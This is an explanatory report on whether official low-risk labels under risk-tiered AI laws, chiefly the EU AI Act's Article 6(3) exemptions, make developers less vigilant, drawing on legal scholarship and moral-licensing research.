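# Whether a low-risk regulatory label reduces developer vigilance about AI harms

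## What a low-risk label is, and what a fall in vigilance would mean

Risk-based AI laws sort systems into tiers, and the tier determines the developer's duties. Developers must test, document and monitor systems in the upper tiers, but have almost no duties for systems in the lowest. A low-risk label is any official status that marks a system as needing few or no safeguards, whether a low tier, an exemption from a higher tier, or a certificate.

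Risk tiers exist to spare effort where it would do little good. An official low-risk label may also lead a developer to stop looking for harm in the system. The developer may then miss unlisted harms in particular, meaning those that the people who drew up the tiers did not anticipate or name. Whether this happens depends on how people and firms behave, and is a separate question from whether lawmakers drew the tiers in the right places.

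The best-known tiered law is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to score their own automated systems with a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

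Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text). A system's class depends mostly on what the system is for, and nobody calculates the risk of each one, so the classes are proxies for risk.

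| Class | What puts a system there | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | One of nine listed practices, such as social scoring | Providers may not sell it and nobody may use it in the banned way | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest ban, on "nudifier" apps |
| High-risk, Annex III | A listed use in one of eight areas | Risk management, testing, data checks, documentation | 2 December 2027 |
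| High-risk, Annex I | A safety role in a product that needs third-party assessment | Largely the same, with sector law taking over for some products | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Certain systems that deal with people or generate content | Inform users; mark generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Residual | Everything else | None of its own | None |

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must pass an outside assessment. Annex III lists particular uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI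 systems* (2026) call that list of uses exhaustive. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, can add a use without going back to the legislature, but only within the eight areas and only if the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed.

The high-risk duties largely require providers to look for risks. Under Article 9, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, evaluate further risks found in data from actual use, and test the system against metrics fixed in advance. Article 10 also requires the provider to examine the data for bias. These duties are not limited to harms already listed, and a provider in the residual class has no equivalent duty.

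Consumer, product-safety and data-protection law still apply to the residual class. So does Article 4 of the Act, which asks every provider for measures to support staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 amendment softened Article 4, which had required providers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best they could. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any particular level.

Some sources count three tiers and others four, mostly because they disagree about whether a class without rules counts as a tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the Commission's original 2021 proposal as having three levels, then shows a pyramid of four with the bottom layer marked "not regulated". The Act's summary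 of its contents covers prohibitions, high-risk requirements and transparency rules, and has no heading for the rest. The transparency class is also not strictly a separate tier, since a high-risk system can have transparency duties too. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, by capability.

The European Commission says that most AI systems pose limited to no risk. If a low-risk label makes developers less vigilant, it does so for most AI systems.

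### A CV-sorting tool, from purpose to tier

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. It must first ask whether the software is an AI system, which depends on whether the software infers from its input how to produce its output. A script that applies rules a person wrote may fall outside the Act.

The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider has only some control over this. According to the European Commission's draft, a product presented as useful for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service will not help if the marketing shows recruiters using the product.

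The tool starts out as high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The Commission's overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. *Employment Spotlight*, a note on the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also puts CV filtering in scope and warns employers that adding a "human in the loop" does not by itself change the result.

It can still get out. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm, and it names four conditions, any one of which will do. Applied to hiring, they would cover roughly the following:

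1. A narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format or spotting duplicates.
2. Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as tidying the wording of an interview report.
3. Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. Software that checks last year's hiring decisions for inconsistencies might qualify.
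4. A preparatory task, such as indexing applications or pulling up the company's hiring rules for the recruiter.

Meeting an exemption condition reveals less about a system's actual danger than the word "exemption" suggests. The European Commission says in its draft that there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether the system poses a risk beyond those conditions. A system that meets one may be treated as posing no significant risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The draft does tell providers to read the conditions narrowly, in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence the decision. But a provider can show that its tool performs a narrow procedural task without measuring how often the tool makes errors, such as misreading a foreign diploma.

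A system whose use is on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. A tool that scores applicants by predicted fit does this. It would also fail the narrow-task condition, because the draft treats scoring and ranking as value judgements. In a less obvious hiring example from the draft, a system looks for departures from a firm's past recruitment decisions. It seems to meet the third condition, but it is not exempt because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling.

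Software that groups CVs by years of experience falls between the format converter and the ranker, and is harder to classify. Under the draft, simple classification by traits such as age or sex is not necessarily profiling; it depends on the purpose. Two careful providers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product. They cannot settle the question by splitting the product into harmless-looking modules, because the draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

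The provider makes all of these judgments itself. Freshfields, a law firm, describes the rule as letting providers "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. Before launch, the provider must write down its reasoning. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), it must explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why there is no profiling. It must also register the system. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can ask for the written reasoning afterwards, but the provider doesn't need their approval beforehand.

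The developer therefore gives this kind of low-risk label to its own product. Writing the assessment might make a team think about harms it would otherwise have ignored, but it might also leave the team attached to a conclusion that saves it a lot of money.

### The law as of December 2026

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

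Sources differ on when the amendment passed. The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May 2026. The official text dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, and is itself dated 8 July. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

The transparency duties started on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes one delay, a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026 for marking the output of content generators already on the market.

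The European Commission published draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and committed to adopting a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* calls the draft a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach.

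Nobody can yet have measured how the high-risk duties affect developers, or how being exempt from them does. Evidence on whether a low-risk label reduces vigilance has to come from other areas where officials assign such labels.

### Three ways a label could lower vigilance

Vigilance here means the effort a developer puts into looking for, testing for and responding to possible harms, including harms that no rule mentions. Possible measures include hours of adversarial testing, the range of users a team tests the product with, the share of complaints it follows up, and the time from report to fix. A thick compliance file is weak evidence of vigilance, because a firm can produce one without changing how it tests.

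Suppose the CV company sells two products, a ranker in the high-risk tier and a format converter that is exempt. After the exemption, the company tests the converter less. There are at least three possible explanations, which are easy to confuse.

One possible mechanism is moral licensing, in which people behave less well after doing, or getting credit for, something good. A team that did its assessment conscientiously might feel it has shown itself to be responsible and allow itself to skip the next round of tests. If this is the mechanism, a label the team earned, such as a certificate, should reduce vigilance more than one the product received by default because it fell into the residual class. The team could also become lax about matters unrelated to the label, because it sees itself differently.

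Complacent people look less carefully because they do not expect trouble. Complacency does not depend on feeling virtuous, so a new engineer who took no part in the assessment and only saw "not high-risk" in the project notes could be just as complacent as the person who wrote it. A complacent team should estimate a lower chance of a serious fault than an unlabelled team would. A few vivid reports of failures in similar converters should undo much of the effect.

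Effort shifting doesn't require anyone's feelings or beliefs to change. Time and staff are limited, and an inspector is likely to ask about the ranker, so the company moves its testers there. This can happen even if everyone knows the converter has problems. The sign of effort shifting is that the high-risk product gains roughly as much effort as the low-risk product loses. A company with only one product can't shift effort between products, and a company with spare testers doesn't need to.

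Effort shifting is also the mechanism closest to what lawmakers want. If the ranker really is more dangerous, moving testers to it may reduce total harm. Calling that a failure of vigilance would require showing that the converter lost more testing than it should have. Moral licensing can't be defended this way, because a team's good feeling about itself is not evidence about its product. Complacency falls between the two, and how defensible it is depends on whether the label was accurate.

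The three can act together, and counting testing hours on the converter alone will not separate them. One would also need to look at the other product, what the staff believe, and how they got the label.

### The label and the duties it removes

A low-risk label usually comes with an absence of legal duties, so it is easy to confuse their effects. For example, a provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for bias. The amended Act permits providers of other systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this creates no obligation to do so. If the converter's developer runs no bias tests, the label may have had no influence, because perhaps the firm never tests for bias unless a law requires it.

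A little notation helps. Take one developer and one system. Let $V_H$ be the developer's vigilance if the system is in the high-risk tier, $V_L$ its vigilance if the system carries a low-risk label, and $V_0$ its vigilance if no law classifies the system at all. Then

$$V_H - V_L = (V_H - V_0) + (V_0 - V_L)$$

The gap on the left is the difference an observer sees between the two tiers. The term $V_H - V_0$ is the vigilance that the high-risk tier adds through its duties, and perhaps through the alarm that the words "high-risk" cause. The quantity in question is $V_0 - V_L$, the vigilance that the low-risk label takes away. It could be zero, if low-tier developers behave like unregulated ones, or negative, if going through the classification exercise makes developers more careful than they would have been without any law.

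The two terms call for different remedies. If the whole gap comes from missing duties, lawmakers can extend some duties to low-risk systems or decide that the saving is worth it. If the label itself reduces vigilance, developers can end up watching a system less closely than if officials had said nothing about its risk, and the problem becomes how officials word and handle the label.

### Why less attention proves little

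Low-risk products should get less attention. A spam filter needs less testing than a system that ranks job applicants, and a firm that split its testing hours evenly between them would waste some. A survey that finds less testing in the low tier is therefore not enough to show a fall in vigilance, because a sensible law would produce the same result. The evidence would have to show that attention falls further than the true risk warrants, or that it falls for harms the label gives no information about.

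Harms that the classification does not list provide a sharper test of whether a label reduces vigilance too far. A provider that establishes that its converter does not materially influence hiring decisions has a reason to worry less about unfair hiring, but it has learned nothing about whether the converter leaks applicants' addresses. If the team also stops checking for leaks, it is relying on the label for a harm that the classification did not assess. The test must still allow for some reduction in concern, because tiers give rough information about overall danger, and simple tools tend to be safer in many ways at once.

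Recorded harm also depends on how hard people look for it. Suppose two tools each contain ten serious faults. One team looks hard and finds eight, while the other, reassured by its tool's low-risk label, finds two. The labelled tool then appears four times safer in the incident record, and anyone who uses that record to check the tiers will conclude that the label was right. A low incident count in a low-risk tier could therefore mean either that the tier is accurate or that nobody is looking for faults.

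An experiment could get around this by fixing the true risk in advance. Researchers would give many development teams the same system with the same planted faults, some of a kind the rules name (such as bias against women) and some of a kind no rule mentions. They would tell a randomly chosen third of the teams that the system is officially low-risk, another third that it is high-risk, and the rest nothing. No team would have extra duties, and pay and deadlines would be equal. If the low-risk teams found fewer faults than the teams told nothing, the label would be the cause, and the results for the unnamed faults would show how far the effect spreads. Giving every team a second system to test would reveal effort shifting. Asking teams for risk estimates would help identify complacency, and having some teams earn the label while others are simply given it would help identify moral licensing.

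A real-world comparison of CV tools that just qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption with those that just miss it may not show whether the label reduces vigilance, because providers classify their own products. A firm that dislikes testing has a strong incentive to design and describe its product so that it qualifies. Any difference in vigilance between the two groups may therefore be a selection effect, meaning that it existed before the label was applied.

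Changes in the rules are more promising, because they change a product's label while the product stays the same. The 2026 amendment, for example, states that AI which serves only user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Some providers who had expected their products to be classed as high-risk through Annex I therefore learned in July 2026 that they would not be, two years before any high-risk duty for such products begins. If these providers have since reduced their testing compared with similar firms that still expect the high-risk label, the loss of duties cannot be the direct cause. It could still be an indirect cause, since firms prepare for duties years ahead and these providers may have stopped preparing.

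No known study of AI developers has made either kind of comparison for a legal risk tier. The duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, so researchers have until then to record a baseline of how much testing providers do.

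## Three views of what the label does

Writers on risk-based law disagree about how a low-risk label affects developers. Some think it makes them less attentive, and others think it directs their attention to where it is most useful. It may also have very little effect, because lawsuits, inspectors and customers already determine how careful a firm is. Most of these writers are arguing about whether tiered law protects people. Their claims about developers are usually assumptions, and few are based on measurements of what developers do.

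### The label dulls attention

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a working paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, presents the broadest version of this view. Paz argues that a tiered law can work only if officials can list the harms in advance, the way a system causes harm stays stable, and firms do not reorganise themselves around the rules. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions. He describes harm from AI as often "emergent", meaning that it arises from the interaction of a model with data practices, business incentives and users, even when none of these is a problem alone.

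Firms then learn where the boundaries lie and design products to fall on the less regulated side. Customers build a system that is low-risk by itself into a larger decision process, where it is no longer low-risk. Harm moves from regulated uses to places with weaker monitoring. The growing number of documents, audits and certificates creates "a false sense of control".

Suppose, for example, that a customer feeds the output of the CV company's format converter into a script that rejects anyone with a gap between jobs. The converter sometimes misreads dates on foreign CVs, which mattered little while a recruiter read the result. With the script, the same errors prevent qualified people from getting an interview. The converter hasn't changed since its developer wrote the exemption, so nothing prompts the developer to look again.

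In Paz's view, the risk lies in how the parties interact, and a tier describes only the system, so he doesn't think finer categories or better data would solve this. He wants regulators to map those interactions and simulate how firms would react to a rule before it takes effect.

Paz argues from general properties of complex systems, not from observations of AI firms. Much of his argument also doesn't concern vigilance. A firm can knowingly design a product to avoid a category, and a customer can repurpose a tool, without the developer becoming less vigilant. Only his point about a false sense of control concerns vigilance, and it is mostly about the paperwork required in the upper tiers. The developer of a bottom-tier product has little paperwork to feel reassured by.

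Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, address the label more directly, writing that systems outside the listed classes are "effectively branded" as posing no risk. Most of these systems are branded this way because they are not on a list, and no official has examined them. A developer who takes "minimal risk" to mean "safe" is therefore relying on a check that nobody made. Smuha and Yeung argue that any such list is bound to leave out some harmful systems, which the European Commission may never add. Cabral likewise argues that the Act lacks an adequate way to review its high-risk list, and sees this as an added danger to people's fundamental rights.

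Smuha and Yeung also describe how providers of high-risk systems might narrow their attention. Article 9 requires providers to look for risks, but one of its paragraphs covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider could read this as permission to ignore the rest. Smuha and Yeung think the law's purpose supports a stricter reading, under which a system may not go on sale if it has unacceptable risks that nobody can reduce.

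Other legal scholars doubt that risk is the right measure. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta compare the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which they treat as rights-based law. They argue that the move from rights to risk tiers weakens the protection of human rights. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act relies on a quantified definition of risk, although violations of human rights are typically hard to quantify. If they are right, a low-risk label gives developers the least information about the harms that are hardest to quantify.

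Campaigners object mostly to letting developers label their own products. In September 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, 118 organisations signed a joint statement, BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, complaining that the company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. Access Now's copy, published under the same title, adds that unscrupulous developers would avoid the basic requirements and put responsible ones at a disadvantage.

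The dispute resumed when the Commission proposed to stop requiring firms to register their Article 6(3) exemptions. epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators* warned that authorities would not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. It contrasted this risk with the Commission's own estimate that the change would save each company about €100. Providers still have to register these exemptions.

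These arguments are about evasion, not complacency, because a firm that exempts its product in bad faith knows the product is risky. Evasion can still affect vigilance through competition, since a careful firm has a reason to cut its own testing if an evader can undercut it on price.

The label may also be wrong. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports on a submission by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. The group wants no exemption for systems that materially influence decisions, even if they appear to meet one of the Article 6(3) conditions. It also thinks some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class. A developer who trusted such an exemption would be mistaken about the product and would also have a reason to be less vigilant.

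### The label directs attention

Testers have limited time, so hours spent on a spam filter can't go to a CV ranker. People who defend risk tiers usually start from this kind of scarcity, although they tend to have inspectors in mind. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, the regulation scholar Julia Black says that regulators are usually short of resources and so have to set priorities, whether or not they have good grounds for them. A legal services regulator once told her that when it reviewed its inspections, it found that staff spent most of the summer visiting firms by the seaside.

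The alternative is to treat everything alike. Black's example is a speed limit that stays the same whatever the road conditions. Such rules cost little to write and enforce, but they cover things that pose no real risk and miss things that do.

Applying this to developers means also assuming that a firm's testers are as stretched as the inspectors, and that the official tiers are a better guide to danger than the firm's own judgement. The second assumption is less certain, because the team that built the converter knows far more about it than the people who wrote Annex III, though the team also has more reason to think well of it.

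Proportionality is also a legal requirement in the EU. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union forbids the Union from going further than its aims require, and under an accompanying protocol, lawmakers should keep burdens on firms and citizens small and in proportion to the goal. Under Recital 26 of the AI Act, the type and content of the rules should likewise match the intensity and scope of the risks from AI. An EU law that placed the full high-risk duties on every spam filter would be open to challenge.

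Someone who accepts this argument can still think the Act draws its tiers badly. Software that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then document why it is not high-risk. A health tool that falls just outside the legal definition of a medical device may escape the high-risk class even though it affects patients. When the Commission proposed the law, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Supporters of proportionality would keep the tiers and fix these faults with better evidence, a weighing of benefits against risks, and regular corrections.

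*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler scheme with two tiers. The upper tier might include medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and legal decisions, and would require a human in the loop and audits of the system in real use. The lower tier might include summarisation, image generation and content recommendation, and would require only clear warnings and information for users. Officials would sort applications by domain, so they would not have to keep up with the internals of each model.

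Stanovsky and colleagues chose domains because they distrust safety tests. They took 160 harmful requests, wrote 20 variants of each that changed details such as capitalization and formatting but kept the meaning, and tested them on 11 language models. Safety scores varied between variants by at least 5% for most models and by as much as 20% for one. The models were small by today's standards, so the figures may not carry over to current ones. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on such tests would "falsely certify unsafe systems".

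This result also gives some support to the fear that labels make developers less attentive, since it shows one way an official approval could be wrong. It doesn't show that anyone becomes less careful after receiving one. It also raises a difficulty for the two-tier proposal, because the experiment's failures involved general chat models giving advice on suicide or drug smuggling, and none of the proposal's upper-tier examples is a general chatbot.

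Another defence of light regulation rests on the problems heavy regulation causes. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the Digital Omnibus mostly bought time. She writes that technical standards are meant to cover healthcare, policing and education alike, so a standard that works in one field is nearly meaningless in another, and that few bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. She does not believe that more rules, procedures and compliance requirements will produce trustworthy AI, and thinks the uncertainty favours firms with "enough lawyers, money and time" to deal with it.

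She criticizes the high-risk regime and does not discuss whether developers in the low tiers relax. But her argument suggests that if lawmakers extended the same duties to every tier, small firms could spend scarce time on forms and end up with symbolic compliance, where a firm meets a requirement on paper without changing its practice. Smuha and Yeung, who want stronger protection, similarly expect one existing duty to descend into box-ticking. It requires public bodies and some private firms to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, with help from an official automated tool.

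Raposo does praise one part of the 2026 amendment, the ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images. She says it closes a real gap, and wishes lawmakers had handled the rest the same way, by finding a specific, demonstrable problem and fixing it. This method can deal with an unlisted harm only after somebody has noticed it, so it depends on the vigilance that a low-risk label may reduce.

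Even an accurate label can misdirect attention. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, imagine two companies, Scatterco, which poses 90 units of risk, and Millco, which poses 80. Scatterco is disorganised and has many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement removes only 20 units there, while the same money removes 60 at Millco. A regulator that spends the money on the company with the highest risk therefore removes only a third as much risk as it could have.

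The same arithmetic applies to testing hours. If the CV ranker has already had months of testing and the converter has had none, the next hour may do more good on the converter. A manager assigning testers needs to know how much risk an hour of work would remove, whereas a tier indicates only roughly how much risk a system poses.

Low risks can also add up. Black says in the interview that together they could have a fairly large impact over time, and that it is hard to decide how much to spend on them. Black and Baldwin (2012) note in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that regulators tend to look at high risks first, although low-risk firms and activities usually make up most of what they regulate.

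### The label hardly matters

If the converter leaks the addresses of ten thousand job applicants, data protection law, consumer law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply, even though the converter is exempt from the high-risk duties. Kaminski and Selbst call such laws "the legal waters AI providers swim in". On this view, a firm's care depends on what it stands to lose, and a firm that neglects harms in a low-tier product would have neglected them without the label too.

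The view draws on research into how firms respond to regulators, though most of the researchers would not go this far. Black and Baldwin describe two firms with similar high risk scores. Both lack information, but only one means well. Training may be enough for that firm, while the other may need the threat of punishment, and a regulator cannot tell from the scores which is which.

Black and Baldwin also explain why regulators find it hard to take credit for good results. If an area goes a year without a salmonella outbreak, the local authority may have inspected well, but retailers may also have demanded better food processing, producers may have improved their practices on their own, or everyone may have been lucky. If the same is true of AI, a customer who insists on seeing test results could influence the converter more than its legal class does. Black and Baldwin also cite work by Gunningham,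 Kagan and Thornton on the "social licence" that firms need to operate, meaning roughly that the public must tolerate what they do.

How a regulator behaves can also matter. Black and Baldwin repeat, as an anecdote, an Australian lawyer's quip about the country's two financial regulators. The lawyer said that firms hand over information when APRA asks for it, but call their lawyers when ASIC does. APRA supervises closely but rarely takes formal action, while ASIC relies more on deterrence.

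Some evidence comes from banking. Banks are supposed to fight money laundering according to their own assessment of where the risk lies. In *What's wrong with the risk-based approach?*, a trade press article, compliance executives say they instead set priorities based on the latest regulatory headlines and enforcement actions. They are complaining about their regulators, so they have a motive to exaggerate. AI developers may also differ from banks, because banks have faced enforcement for years, while the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet begun.

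Liability is probably the most important force on the list, but in Europe it may be too weak to support this view. Kaminski and Selbst explain that liability normally serves as a backstop to product safety rules and lets injured people seek redress. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, which leaves liability rules to differ between member states, although Kaminski and Selbst cite an argument that existing EU product liability law still brings them closer together. Public enforcement may not fill the gap. Smuha and Yeung acknowledge that some companies may be more prudent than others, but say that protection will ultimately depend on enforcement, which they do not expect to be strong.

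The label is also hard to separate from the forces that supposedly outweigh it. Regulators cannot enforce every rule in every firm, so many send inspectors to the highest risks. If inspections keep firms careful and a low-risk label keeps inspectors away, the label reduces vigilance indirectly. It could similarly weaken the threat of lawsuits, since a company might cite its classification in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Insurers, auditors and customers could also follow the classification.

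### Where the views part

The CV company, with its high-risk ranker and its exempt converter, can serve as a test case. The table shows what each view would predict if nothing else changed.

| Event | The label dulls attention | The label directs attention | The label hardly matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials rename the low tier "not assessed" | The converter gets more testing | The converter gets more testing and the ranker gets less | Testing stays the same |
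| The company hires more testers than it needs | The converter still gets too little testing | The converter gets the testing it needs | Any neglect has another cause, such as a lack of demanding customers |
| Two similar firms, each with one product, get different labels but the same duties | The firm with the low-risk label tests less than it would with no label | Neither firm has another product to move testers to or from | Both firms test equally |
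| A customer puts the converter to a new use | The company relies on the old label | The company reclassifies the converter and moves testers to it | The company checks again if it could face lawsuits or lose sales |

Behind these predictions are five factual disputes.

1. **Does official approval relax people?** Those who think the label dulls attention need this to be true. If people who hear that something is low-risk look just as hard as people who hear nothing, the worries about evasion and repurposing remain, but the label itself is not making anyone less vigilant.
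2. **Do professionals move effort away from items marked low-risk?** Both the critics and the defenders of tiers can accept that they do. They disagree about whether the hours go to something more dangerous, and whether the cut is larger than the difference in risk justifies.
3. **Do certified or exempted firms get worse?** Carelessness alone could be a selection effect, which would fit the view that the label hardly matters. A decline that begins after the label arrives, with no other change to explain it, would count against that view.
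4. **Do AI developers respond to tiers at all?** A company's lawyers may know a product's legal class while its engineers have never heard of it. The label could then change the paperwork and leave the testing alone. If engineers do respond, it matters whether they are reacting to the label or to the duties attached to it.
5. **Do unlisted harms arise in low tiers?** If they seldom do, or are minor when they do, a loss of vigilance there costs little, and moving testers to high-risk systems is a good bargain even if the label makes people complacent. If serious ones arise there often, the saving in effort looks much less attractive, and the low tiers are also where developers have the fewest duties to look for them.

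## Moral licensing: whether credit for good conduct makes people less careful

Moral licensing, in which credit for good conduct leads to worse conduct later, is one reason to expect official approval to make people less careful. On this theory, a team whose CV-ranking software has just earned a fairness certificate would be slower to investigate the next complaint of bias. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments on licensing, mostly about prejudice, charity, cheating and the environment. The early ones suggested a modest effect, but larger and stricter studies have often failed to find it.

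### The hiring experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) made the idea prominent with three experiments. In the first, a researcher approached 202 Princeton undergraduates with a short survey. One group judged whether five statements, such as "Most women are not really smart", were right or wrong. A second group judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which made them harder to reject, and a third group judged none. On average, the "most" group rejected 4.15 of the five statements and the "some" group rejected 2.49, so the "most" group had more opportunity to show they were not sexist.

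The students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to bargain with building foremen, and said whether the job suited one sex better. On a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral and higher numbers favouring men, men averaged 5.1 in the "most" group, 4.4 in the "some" group and 4.6 in the group that had seen no statements. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups, perhaps because the statements had insulted them.

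Simply reading sexist statements might have made the men's answers more sexist, so Monin and Miller asked 39 other men to rate how ambiguous the statements were instead of accepting or rejecting them. The wording of the statements had no effect on these men's answers about the job.

In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant had by far the best record. For some students this applicant was a white woman or a Black man, and for the rest he was a white man, like the other four. Students then considered either the cement job or a post in a rural police force whose officers told racist jokes. Those who'd had the chance to pick the woman or the Black man leaned further towards a man for the cement job or a white officer for the police post, averaging 4.8 against 4.4 for the other students.

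Participants who picked the best applicant revealed little about their views, since rejecting her would have hurt the firm. Monin and Miller concluded that people treat even slight evidence of their own goodwill as proof of virtue. If they are right, even a certificate that was easy to get could make a developer feel licensed to be less careful.

The third experiment, with 30 students, tested whether the audience mattered. Some students answered the police question for a second experimenter, who did not know whom they had picked. They averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who had one experimenter throughout (4.9) and well above students with no chance to pick a Black applicant (4.2). Monin and Miller took this to mean that a good record reassures people about themselves, and does not merely improve how they look to others. But each group had only about ten students, and later evidence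 suggests otherwise.

### Balance, credentials and consistency

In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe two main explanations of licensing. The older one, moral credits, compares good deeds to deposits in a bank account and bad deeds to withdrawals. People with enough credit feel they can do something bad, even in an unrelated area. A team that had passed a demanding fairness audit might feel entitled to skip a security check.

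The other explanation is moral credentials, in which a good record changes how people interpret what they do next. It should work only if the later act is ambiguous and in the same area as the earlier one. A team with a fairness certificate might dismiss a gap between men's and women's scores as a quirk of the data, because it doesn't think of itself as building biased software. The certificate would not make the team less careful about security, which is a different area. This is close to complacency, except that the team is confident in itself rather than in the product.

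Judging by older research, good conduct should lead to more good conduct. In a study by Freedman and Fraser, people who had answered a short telephone survey about household products were later more willing to let five men inspect their home for two hours. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. The usual explanation is that people infer what they are like from their past actions, then try to act accordingly. An initial act that took effort should have more influence, because it seems to reveal more about the person.

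The consistency theory implies that an AI team that spent six months earning a certificate will test more thoroughly afterwards. Monin and Miller guessed that people stay consistent when refusing a second request would plainly contradict their first act, but that licensing can occur when the second act is ambiguous. They left this to later research.

### What happened to the first estimates

Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Suppose the time development teams spend testing a product has a standard deviation of 10 hours. If certified teams test for 3.1 hours less on average than uncertified ones, then $d = 0.31$.

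If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that a random person from the licensed group behaves worse than a random person from the control group is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. For $d = 0.31$, the chance is about 59%. No effect would give 50%.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found that people behaved somewhat less morally after good conduct, with an average effect of d = 0.31. The studies averaged 81 participants each, but a study needs about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Published studies also showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals had held back disappointing results.

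Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias. They took the data from a later meta-analysis, fixed coding errors (an effect of about 0.5 had been entered as 3.2) and merged overlapping results. This left 76 effects with an average of 0.27.

Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections for unpublished studies. The first uses the fact that a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. If small studies that miss significance go unpublished, the published ones will show larger effects than big studies do. Fitting a line through this pattern gives the effect expected from a perfectly precise study, which was $d = -0.05$, indistinguishable from zero. The second correction estimates how likely a non-significant study is to be published and adjusts the average to match. It gave $d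 = 0.18$, or a chance of about 55%. They think the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

### Running the experiments again

Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, so new experiments are a better check. An earlier paper by Blanken and colleagues, *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated a study in which people who wrote about their own good traits later gave less to charity. None of the three attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, confirmed the effect.

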